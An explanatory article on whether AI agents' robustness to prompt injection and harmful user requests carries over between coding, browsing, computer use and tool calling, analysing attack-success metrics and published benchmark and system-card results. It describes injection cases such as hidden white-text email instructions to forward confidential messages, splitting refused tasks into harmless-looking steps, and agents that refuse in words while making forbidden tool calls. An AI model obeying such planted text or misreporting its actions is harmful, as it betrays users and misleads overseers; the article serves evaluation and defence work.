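# Does an AI agent's robustness on one surface, such as coding or browsing, carry over to others?

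## What is an agentic surface, and what would it mean for robustness to carry over?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, clicking through web pages and sending messages. People use agents to fix programs, sort email, book appointments and fill in forms. While working, an agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of it may come from a person who wants to misdirect the agent. A robust agent carries on with its user's task regardless. Developers and researchers mostly measure robustness in one kind of environment at a time, such as a code repository or a web browser. The resulting score can be treated as a property of the model only if robustness in one environment goes together with robustness in the others.

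### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, known as the harness, supplies its inputs and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for a specific action, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. The tool calls are the agent's actions, and their outputs are its observations.

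Some details of the cycle matter for security. Tool descriptions are in the prompt before the model has done anything, so a tool's author can put text in front of the model even if the agent never uses the tool. Each new prompt also contains the whole previous one, so anything the model read at step three is still there at step thirty, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. Protection can also vary within a single harness. The sandbox Bolin describes confines Codex's own command-line tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

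Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from. Both lie outside the model, and changing either can alter what the same model does under attack. For security testing, these similarities matter more than the distinction, so "harness" can refer to both.

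### Surfaces and entry points

A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in, together with the tools it uses. Four surfaces are common. The examples for three of them come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The example for browsing, the fourth, comes from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*.

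| Surface | How the agent acts | An ordinary task | Where an outsider's text can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shell commands and file edits in a repository | Review a proposed code change | Comments, configuration files, descriptions of proposed changes |
| Browsing | Opening pages, clicking, filling in forms | Read recent email and draft replies to meeting requests | Web pages, embedded documents, advertisements |
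| Computer use | Mouse and keyboard, guided by screenshots | Handle a request in a booking system | Sidebars and advertisements on the screen |
| Tool calling | Named functions, such as one that fetches the inbox | Check for urgent email | Message and review fields in a tool's output |

The surfaces overlap. Dziemian and colleagues file WASP, a test in which agents operate websites, under computer use, while *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it under browser agents. The agent in *INFUSE*'s own benchmark does everything, including fetching material from the internet, through one shell command per turn. Two results may therefore share a label when the agents had rather different tools, or have different labels when the agents had much in common.

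Many papers also use "surface" in a narrower sense, to mean an entry point, the part of the agent's input where hostile text arrives. The full title of *INFUSE* includes the phrase "unified surface benchmark", but its surfaces are file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, all within a single terminal agent. *LivePI* (2026) likewise counts email and local documents as injection surfaces. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compare a tool's output with a tool's description, both of which belong to tool calling. Anthropic uses the word in the broader sense, for coding, tool use, computer use and browser use, in its system card (a developer's published report on the testing of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. A reader who misses the difference could mistake a finding about several entry points on one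 surface for a finding about several surfaces.

The surface and the entry point are related but distinct. The same malicious email can reach a model as the output of an email tool, as text on a web page or as pixels in a screenshot. Moving from tool calling to computer use changes the surface and, almost unavoidably, the entry point too.

### Robust against what?

The word "robustness" covers at least three things in this field. The first is resistance to a third party who plants instructions in material the agent will read. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task. The second is resistance to a malicious user who directly asks the agent to do harm, in which case it should decline. The third is the ability to recover from problems that involve no hostility and continue the task, such as when a page fails to load, a tool returns an error, or a user words the same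 request in an unusual way.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another, even on a single surface. When Anthropic gave its coding agent requests that broke its usage policy, Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of them, no better than the 89.42% refused by the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. But when instructions were planted in coding environments, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8, both with extended reasoning switched off. Only the second test supports calling Opus 5 "more robust at coding" than Opus 4.8.

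Most of the evidence on several surfaces concerns attacks by the third party, known as indirect prompt injection. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer reviews of a toaster, and one reviewer has added a line asking AI assistants to end their summary with the word "banana". If the agent does so, the injection has worked, because the agent has treated a sentence in a review as though the user had written it. Sakib and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models being unable to reliably separate instructions from untrusted content in the same prompt.

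Real attackers want more than a stray word. In Anthropic's example, an email that looks like a vendor's enquiry contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Dziemian and colleagues give a case that is harder to notice, in which an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user misses the deadline.

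### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers differ in what they count as an attack and as a success.

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack, which is the numerator of the attack success rate (ASR). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores only the single model turn after the injection. It gives 0.4 for calling the attacker's chosen tool and up to 0.6 more for passing that tool the correct details, and it counts only totals above 0.99 as successes. An agent that calls the tool but omits one of two required details scores 0.7, so it counts as having resisted. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent also gives no sign of it in its final message, so an agent that did the harmful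 thing and openly reported it would count as safe. Nguyen and colleagues scored their runs in two ways and got a mean ASR of 15.4% from automatic checks and 19.6% from a language model acting as judge.

The denominator makes a larger difference. A scenario is one task with one goal for the attacker, who may try many times within it. Attempt-level ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed. Scenario-level ASR after *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues use "ASR" for the attempt-level rate, *Agent Swarms* uses it for a share of scenarios, and Anthropic's system card reports both measures.

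If each attack attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For an agent that resists 98% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

But that result holds only if the 2% applies to every scenario. Suppose instead that two scenarios in ten have a 10% chance of being broken on each attempt and the other eight cannot be broken. The average is still 2%. After 50 attempts, each of the two weak scenarios has a 99.5% chance of having been broken (1 − 0.9^50), so scenario-level ASR is about 20%, and more attempts cannot raise it above that.

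| Attempts per scenario | 2% chance in every scenario | 10% in two of ten, zero in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |
| 200 | 98% | 20% |

The attempt-level figure does not distinguish between these two agents. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 with extended reasoning and 200 attempts per scenario come close to this case. Attempts succeeded 0.56% of the time in coding and 0.54% in computer use, but they broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. If the successes had been spread evenly across scenarios, the formula would predict about 27 of 40 and 9 of 14. All of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. A company worried about how many of its workflows an attacker could eventually break would conclude that coding was much weaker than computer use, although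 fourteen scenarios are few and one more broken scenario would have doubled the computer-use count.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and count equally. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which examines attempts to talk chat models out of their restrictions, shows how much testers have to decide. One experiment put each of 50 harmful requests to the same model 100 times, and a scoring rule had to reduce each set of 100 answers to a single success or failure. Another modified two attack methods so that each could produce at most five candidate answers per goal. Without a step like this, a comparison of two attacks (or two surfaces) partly measures how many tries each one had.

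Attempts are not independent when an adaptive attacker, human or automated, revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on agents that researchers had trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers who kept rewriting for around 250 tries broke into up to 10% of 40 tasks. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of adapting, because the second figure counts tasks rather than attempts, and the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. Still, a low attack success rate on a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can change the wording.

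An ASR may be measured on a model alone or on a model with safeguards, meaning protections outside the model. Anthropic uses probes that scan tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls the model makes. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. If a vendor runs a safeguard in its browser product but not in its coding product, a difference in ASR between the two may come from the safeguard rather than the model.

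ASR should be reported with the benign success rate, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. The trained agent described by Help Net Security passes this check, since its benign success rate was 64.95%, compared with 61.86% before training. The same article describes a filter that blocked slightly more attacks in one test, but with the filter in place, the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time while under attack.

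### Three claims about carrying over

R(*m*, *s*) is the ASR of model *m* on surface *s*, with the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards held fixed. A lower value means the model is more robust. Saying that robustness "carries over" from surface *s* to surface *t* can mean three things.

- **Level.** If R(*m*, *s*) is low, R(*m*, *t*) is low as well, for instance below the same 5% limit. A company needs this claim if it wants to move an agent from coding to browsing on the strength of coding tests.
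- **Ranking.** If model *a* has a lower ASR than model *b* on *s*, it has a lower ASR on *t*. This is enough for a buyer choosing between models, who may accept that both do worse on the new surface.
- **Improvement.** If a new version of a model has a lower ASR than the old version on *s*, its ASR falls by a similar proportion on *t*. A developer who trains against attacks in one environment and hopes to have fixed the problem elsewhere relies on this.

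The following figures are invented. They show attempt-level ASR for two versions of model A and for a competitor, B. Coding was the first surface tested.

| Model | Coding | Browsing | Computer use | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, old version | 4% | 40% | 2% | 48% |
| A, new version | 1% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

From coding to browsing, the ranking carries over, and so does the improvement, since the new version of A cuts the old version's rate to a quarter on both surfaces. The level doesn't carry over, because every rate is ten times higher in browsing. In computer use, the level carries over from coding, with all three models under 5%, but the ranking and the improvement don't, because B is the best of the three and the new version of A is worse than the old one. In tool calling, only the improvement carries over. A's rate again falls to a quarter, but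 it starts far higher than in coding, and B ranks ahead of A.

A ranking can also stay the same across surfaces when an improvement barely carries over. If the browsing figures had been 20% for the old version of A, 19% for the new one and 19.5% for B, the order would be the same as in coding, but users of A would have gained almost nothing in browsing from the upgrade.

Claims about improvement, level and ranking are easy to confuse. Anthropic states that Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 on every surface it evaluated. It tested each surface separately, so this claim requires no inference from one surface to another. Nor does it imply that Opus 5 is equally robust on all of them. Without safeguards, its attempt-level ASR ranges from 0.54% in computer use to 3.70% in browsing. Nguyen and colleagues limit their absolute rates to the one harness they used for the main experiments. That caution concerns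 level, and it leaves open whether the models would rank in the same order in another harness.

R(*m*, *s*) is also an idealisation that researchers have not measured exactly. A matched comparison of two surfaces would change only the surface, but Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use also differed in how the attacker was trained. The coding attacker practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones, so that test depended partly on attack transfer, the tendency of an attack found against one model to work on another. The computer-use attacker trained directly on the test cases. Sakib and colleagues matched entry points closely by keeping the task, harness and success test constant and moving identical text from a tool's output to its description. When the surface changes, the tools and tasks have to change too, and they will account for some of any difference in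 ASR.

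## Does a model that refuses harmful requests in chat also refuse them as an agent?

Developers train chat models to refuse users who ask for help with harm, such as writing a threatening letter or breaking into an account. In 2024, researchers began checking whether the same models still refused when they could carry out the request themselves. Their measurements were early evidence that robustness in one setting may not carry over to another. The attacker in these tests is the user, so they don't measure robustness to indirect prompt injection.

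A model may refuse less often as an agent than in chat simply because agent tasks are often ambiguous. Scanning a network, for example, may be criminal or legitimate depending on who owns the network. A model that refuses an openly malicious question in chat may therefore be right to carry out a vaguer task as an agent. A study can show that the agent setting itself reduces refusals only if it uses the same request in both settings, and the main studies differ in how well they do this.

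### The same requests in chat and in a browser

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, each paired with a chat request for the same harm. In 47 of the tasks, the agent is asked for harmful content, such as a defamatory post, and in the other 53 it is asked for a harmful series of actions, such as guessing the password to someone else's account. The researchers took 54 of the chat requests from two existing safety tests and wrote the other 46 themselves. They changed each chat request as little as possible to make it a browser task. For example, a request to write a blackmail message became a request to write one and send it to a given address. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites. GPT-4o judged whether the model or agent had attempted the harm, regardless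 of whether it succeeded.

The first two columns of figures show how many of the 100 requests each model attempted when the user simply asked. For the last column, some of the researchers reworded the refused tasks by hand to try to get the agent to attempt them.

| Model | Chat | Browser | Browser, with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 22 | 70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 11 | 40 |
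| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 10 | 73 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 13 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 24 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 25 | 65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 67 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 74 | 98 |

The level of robustness did not carry over from chat to the browser. GPT-4o refused nearly nine in ten harmful requests in chat but far fewer in the browser. The models' ranking was more consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first place in chat to fourth in the browser, but the other seven models kept the same order, ties aside. That order is uncertain, though, because most of the chat scores are only a few requests apart.

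*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, includes a control that addresses the ambiguity objection. The researchers gave the browser tasks to models that had dummy tools, such as one for sending email, but no browser. These models refused about as often as they did in chat. If the new wording had made the requests vaguer, refusals should have dropped here too. Length alone did not explain the drop either, since placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before each chat request made only Gemini more compliant. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training had not covered models acting as agents.

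The scoring may still have been stricter on the agents. In the 53 action tasks, an agent could count as attempting the harm once it had started on the job, whereas a chat model had to write something harmful. Even if none of those 53 should have counted as attempts, GPT-4o would still have attempted at least 21 of the 47 content tasks in the browser, compared with at most 12 in chat. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures would be 14 and 8. The other six models each attempted 25 or fewer browser tasks in total, so the same calculation cannot rule out a scoring effect for them. Each agent also completed ten harmless tasks beforehand, so the low rates for some models probably don't come from an inability to use the browser.

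Other researchers have found similar drops in refusals. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them on its own. Saha and colleagues found that placing a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) 1.6 times as successful on average.

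### Late refusals and failed attempts

BrowserART scores each task yes or no, so its results don't show whether an agent refused at once or stopped halfway. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) instead graded web agents on four risk levels. The test has 250 harmful tasks on four imitation websites: a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one that has similar wording and requires similar skills. Human raters graded two of the agents on 150 of the harmful tasks.

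| Risk level | What the agent does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses immediately | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | Starts the task, then refuses | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | Tries to complete the task and fails | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| 4 | Completes the task | 6.2% | 22.2% |

Claude refused 64% of the tasks, mostly after it had started work. A late refusal does little harm in chat, but an agent may already have changed something on the website. Qwen almost never refused, but it failed at most of the tasks and completed only about a fifth. A more capable model that refused as rarely would do more damage. An automated judge put the refusal rates of the other three agents at 31.4% for GPT-4o, 30.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 11.4% for Llama 3.2 90B.

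Tur and colleagues used the harmless twin of each harmful task to distinguish agents that were unwilling to do the harmful task from those that were unable to. Their normalised safety score is the share of harmful tasks an agent did not complete, counting only pairs in which it completed the harmless task. Claude scored 55.0%, GPT-4o 31.7% and Qwen 21.5%. The score does not fully separate unwillingness from inability, because an unreliable agent can complete the harmless task and then fail at the harmful one. Llama scored 34.0%, higher than GPT-4o, even though it refused far less often.

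*SAFEARENA* concludes that safety training transfers poorly to web tasks. The low refusal rates fit that conclusion, but the main experiments did not test the same requests in chat, so they do not measure a drop in refusals from chat to web tasks. Tur and colleagues included only tasks whose harmful intent should be plain from the request, but some of their examples are less clearly harmful, such as a question about the price range of psychedelics in a shop, which a chat model might well answer too.

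Another of their experiments shows how much refusal depends on seeing the whole request. A person took 49 tasks that Claude had refused and gave each one to the agent as a series of ordinary-looking steps. Claude carried out all 49, with an average of 1.26 attempts per task.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Kumar and colleagues found cases in their agents' logs where an agent apologised, said it could not help, and then clicked the search button anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this mismatch in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models, each from a different developer, simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each field, the models received seven requests for data or actions that the rules forbade. Five used a known jailbreak technique, and the other two were plain requests.

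Within each run, Cartagena and Teixeira compared whether the model made a forbidden tool call with whether its final message was a refusal containing none of the personal data planted in the tools. Both measures came from the same request, so the objection about different requests does not apply to the mismatch between them. Because the requests were not also run in ordinary chat, the study does not show how often these models would have refused there.

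They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives from its harness. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. Each figure below comes from about 750 runs.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, cautious prompt | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt | Refusal with a forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt |
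|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 8% |

With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79.3%) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7.2%. The cautious prompt reduced these mismatches between words and actions, but 219 remained across the six models, in about 5% of runs. A company that monitors its agents by looking for refusals in their messages would miss all of these forbidden calls.

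The mismatch is less damning than it sounds, because the tool calls come before the final message. A model may have opened a file, seen what it contained and then declined to pass it on. The design probably also inflates the count. In a third of the runs, the harness blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, and a model that then reported it could not access the records might have counted as refusing. Blocking also kept personal data out of the final messages, and a message containing such data could not count as a refusal. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 mismatches, but only 511 came from the two-thirds of runs without blocking, so about half seem to come from the third with blocking.

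Ambiguous requests are a bigger problem for the raw rates of forbidden calls. One kind asked the model to gather everything on the patients in a clinical trial, which trial staff might legitimately want. Cartagena and Teixeira warn that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools, since it made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Their caution about over-refusal is fair, but a model that correctly refuses these requests would also leave the records unopened. The harmless control tasks can't show whether Claude over-refuses, because they measure whether a model made forbidden calls, not whether it completed the task.

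GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs with one system prompt and 73% with another, although the tools and requests were the same. Coding and browsing products usually have different system prompts, and that alone could produce a large difference in refusals between them.

### Malicious coding and computer use in 2026

Anthropic reports refusal rates for malicious tasks on two agentic surfaces in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The coding test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones that sound similar, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Each model received every request ten times. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Neither test included the extra safeguards that may protect the released products.

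| Model | Malicious coding refused | Permitted coding tasks completed | Malicious computer use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Each model's refusal rate still differs between the two surfaces, by 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points. Three of the models refused more often in coding, and Opus 5 refused more often in computer use. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate in coding and the highest in computer use, so the ranking did not carry over either. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 in computer use also did not carry over to coding. The share of malicious tasks not refused fell from 18.30% to 6.25% in computer use but hardly changed in coding. The coding rates are close enough that their order may be chance, but the gain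 in computer use amounts to 13 or 14 tasks out of 112.

The ambiguity objection is strongest here because the requests differ between the two surfaces. The coding test covers cyberattacks, while the computer-use test mostly covers other harms. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved mostly on tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Opus 5 may have become better at recognising those harms on any surface, in which case the difference in results reflects the subject of the request more than the surface.

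Sonnet 5 led in coding but completed only 91.55% of the permitted tasks, while the other three models completed over 99%. Anthropic noted the same trade-off when it released Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. The card has no matching figure for harmless computer-use tasks, so some of Opus 5's gain there could come from greater caution in general.

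The Opus 5 card covers election manipulation both in chat and in an agentic setting. In chat, Opus 5 declined all 300 prohibited requests about elections. When Anthropic gave its models simulated social media accounts and told them to run a campaign to discourage people from voting, the fully trained models also refused. The chat and agent requests were not matched, and the agent test had only two scenarios (the other was about inflaming social divisions), but the models refused in both settings when the harm was this obvious.

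## What do developers find when they test one model on several surfaces?

Anthropic has run separate tests of indirect prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing since at least Claude Opus 4.5. Its system cards therefore let readers compare the same model across surfaces. Some of the differences are very large, but much of their size comes from changes in the tests.

### Anthropic's results by surface

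In coding and computer use, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. It makes 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan has strengthened the coding attacker twice since Opus 4.6, and the table below numbers the three versions. In browsing, the attacker gets ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier browser test used automated attacks on 389 scenarios. The later test uses attacks that professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system) found in more complex web environments, 129 of them at first and 110 in the September test.

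The figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 (24 July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026). The Opus 4.6 card also covers Opus 4.5, and the Fable 5.1 card includes a retest of Opus 5.

| Model | Surface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Attempt-level ASR, no safeguards | Scenario-level ASR, no safeguards | Attempt-level ASR, safeguards on | Scenario-level ASR, safeguards on |
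|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | Shade 1 | 200 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browsing | Automated | 10 | 6.40% | 18.8% | 0.40% | 1.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Shade 1 | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browsing | Automated | 10 | 0.29% | 2.1% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
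| Sonnet 4.6 | Coding | Shade 1 | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Coding | Shade 2 | 200 | 12.71% | 90.0% | 2.99% | 80.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 12.0% | 42.9% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browsing | Automated | 10 | 0.24% | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browsing | Human | 10 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Shade 2 | 200 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |
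| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Human | 10 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5, July | Coding | Shade 2 | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 0.18% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5, July | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 0.25% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, July | Browsing | Human | 10 | 3.70% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5, September | Coding | Shade 2 | 200 | 2.68% | 67.5% | 0.39% | 27.5% |
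| Opus 5, September | Coding | Shade 3 | 200 | 90.93% | 100% | 18.21% | 100% |
| Opus 5, September | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.18% | 7.1% | 0.18% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, September | Browsing | Human | 10 | 2.09% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Shade 2 | 200 | 9.26% | 77.5% | 2.05% | 45.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Shade 3 | 200 | 56.87% | 95.0% | 12.80% | 90.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 14.3% | 0.07% | 14.3% |
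| Fable 5.1 | Browsing | Human | 10 | 2.64% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |

All the models used extended reasoning, except in the automated browser tests that Anthropic ran with safeguards on. In extended reasoning, a model works through a problem in writing before it acts.

### Opus 4.6 in coding and computer use

Of the February results, Opus 4.6 has the largest gap between coding and computer use. Shade never succeeded against it in coding, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use, 17.8% of attempts succeeded, and Shade broke 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%).

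The two computer-use figures show that attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts per scenario would be enough to break 78.6% of scenarios (1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 79%). After 200 attempts, the chance of even one scenario surviving would be negligible, but three survived. Shade also broke 11 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.5, where 28.0% of its attempts succeeded. The upgrade to Opus 4.6 therefore cut the attempt-level success rate by more than a third but did not reduce the number of scenarios a persistent attacker could break.

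Opus 4.6's computer-use result depended on the attacker. Anthropic's new attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time and the previous version 0%. Anthropic had replaced the previous version because it no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. The gap between Opus 4.6's coding and computer-use results therefore doesn't show that the model was safe in coding and unsafe in computer use.

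Anthropic described no such upgrade to the coding attacker in February. When it later found that Shade could not break its latest models in coding, Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The Opus 4.8 card gives no new coding score for Opus 4.6, but it reports that Sonnet 4.6's attempt-level ASR in coding rose from 0.0% to 12.71%, close to its 12.0% in computer use. Measured by scenario, coding now looked much worse than computer use, at 90.0% against 42.9%. The new attacker was trained against Sonnet 4.6 itself, so its results may exaggerate the model's weakness, but the earlier 0.0% was still a poor predictor of how a stronger attacker would perform.

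### New attackers and the weakest surface

Anthropic tends to replace a test when its models score close to zero on it, and it replaces the tests for different surfaces at different times. A surface with a newer test can therefore look weaker than one with an older test.

Opus 4.8 had a near-zero attack success rate on the automated browser test, so Anthropic commissioned professional red-teamers, and the model's rate on their attacks was 31.5%. Switching from the automated test to the red-teamers' attacks raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 0.24% to 50.7%. In the card for Opus 4.8, browsing was by far the weakest surface, whereas in February it had looked much safer than computer use.

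In July, Opus 5 was about equally robust in coding and computer use, with attack success rates of 0.56% and 0.54%. In September, less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported rates of 90.93% in coding and 0.18% in computer use. The model and the 40 coding scenarios hadn't changed, but Gray Swan had trained the third version of its coding attacker for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. A computer-use attacker with as much training might also do far better than the current one.

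Anthropic considers the third attacker's conditions more permissive than those real attackers face, because Gray Swan optimised it on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker rarely knows the exact task in advance or gets 200 attempts without being noticed, so there is good reason to expect fewer than nine in ten attacks to succeed in practice. But these two advantages don't explain the difference from the computer-use result, because the attacker had both there too.

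The new attacker also changed how the models ranked on coding. Against the second version, Opus 5 was the second most robust, behind Sonnet 5 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. Against the third, Sonnet 5 was still the most robust, with an ASR of 19.47%, but Opus 5 had the highest ASR of the four. If a ranking can change this much within one surface, it is weak evidence for the ranking on another.

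### The zero in browsing

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 0% success rate for attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. The figure is correct, but it depends on auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which combines its probes with its tool-call classifier. When Anthropic switched both off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, across 11 of the 129 scenarios.

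The zero is weak evidence of Opus 5's own robustness, because Claude Mythos 5, a much less robust model, also scored zero with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time and broke 71 scenarios. The protected figure is still more relevant for users of Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic tested, because Cowork always runs the probes and offers auto mode. For an agent built on Opus 5 without those protections, 3.70% is the better starting point.

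Safeguards also help more on some surfaces than on others. For Opus 4.8, they cut attempt-level ASR by 98% in browsing, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. Each figure compares results with and without safeguards for the same model, scenarios and attacker, so differences in test difficulty matter less.

Even a large cut in the attempt-level success rate may not stop a persistent attacker. Against the third coding attacker, probes lowered the rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.8, the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight with safeguards on. Anthropic traced the difference to one scenario in which the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts.

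### When a different model answers

The September results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic now runs these tests with its blocking classifiers on. These classifiers check for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests and can redirect them to an older model. Requests that look like cyberattacks go to Opus 4.8, and coding tasks trigger this fallback far more often than computer-use tasks do.

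In the coding test with the second attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1. In computer use, 10% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable 5.1's attempt-level attack success rates of 9.26% in coding and 0.07% in computer use therefore mostly means comparing Opus 4.8 in coding with Fable 5.1 in computer use. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the coding requests in the retest of Opus 5, which probably explains much of the rise in Opus 5's rate from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September against what appears to be the same attacker.

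No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test, or on the 2,826 it answered itself against the third attacker. This is encouraging, but the classifier diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been the weaker ones.

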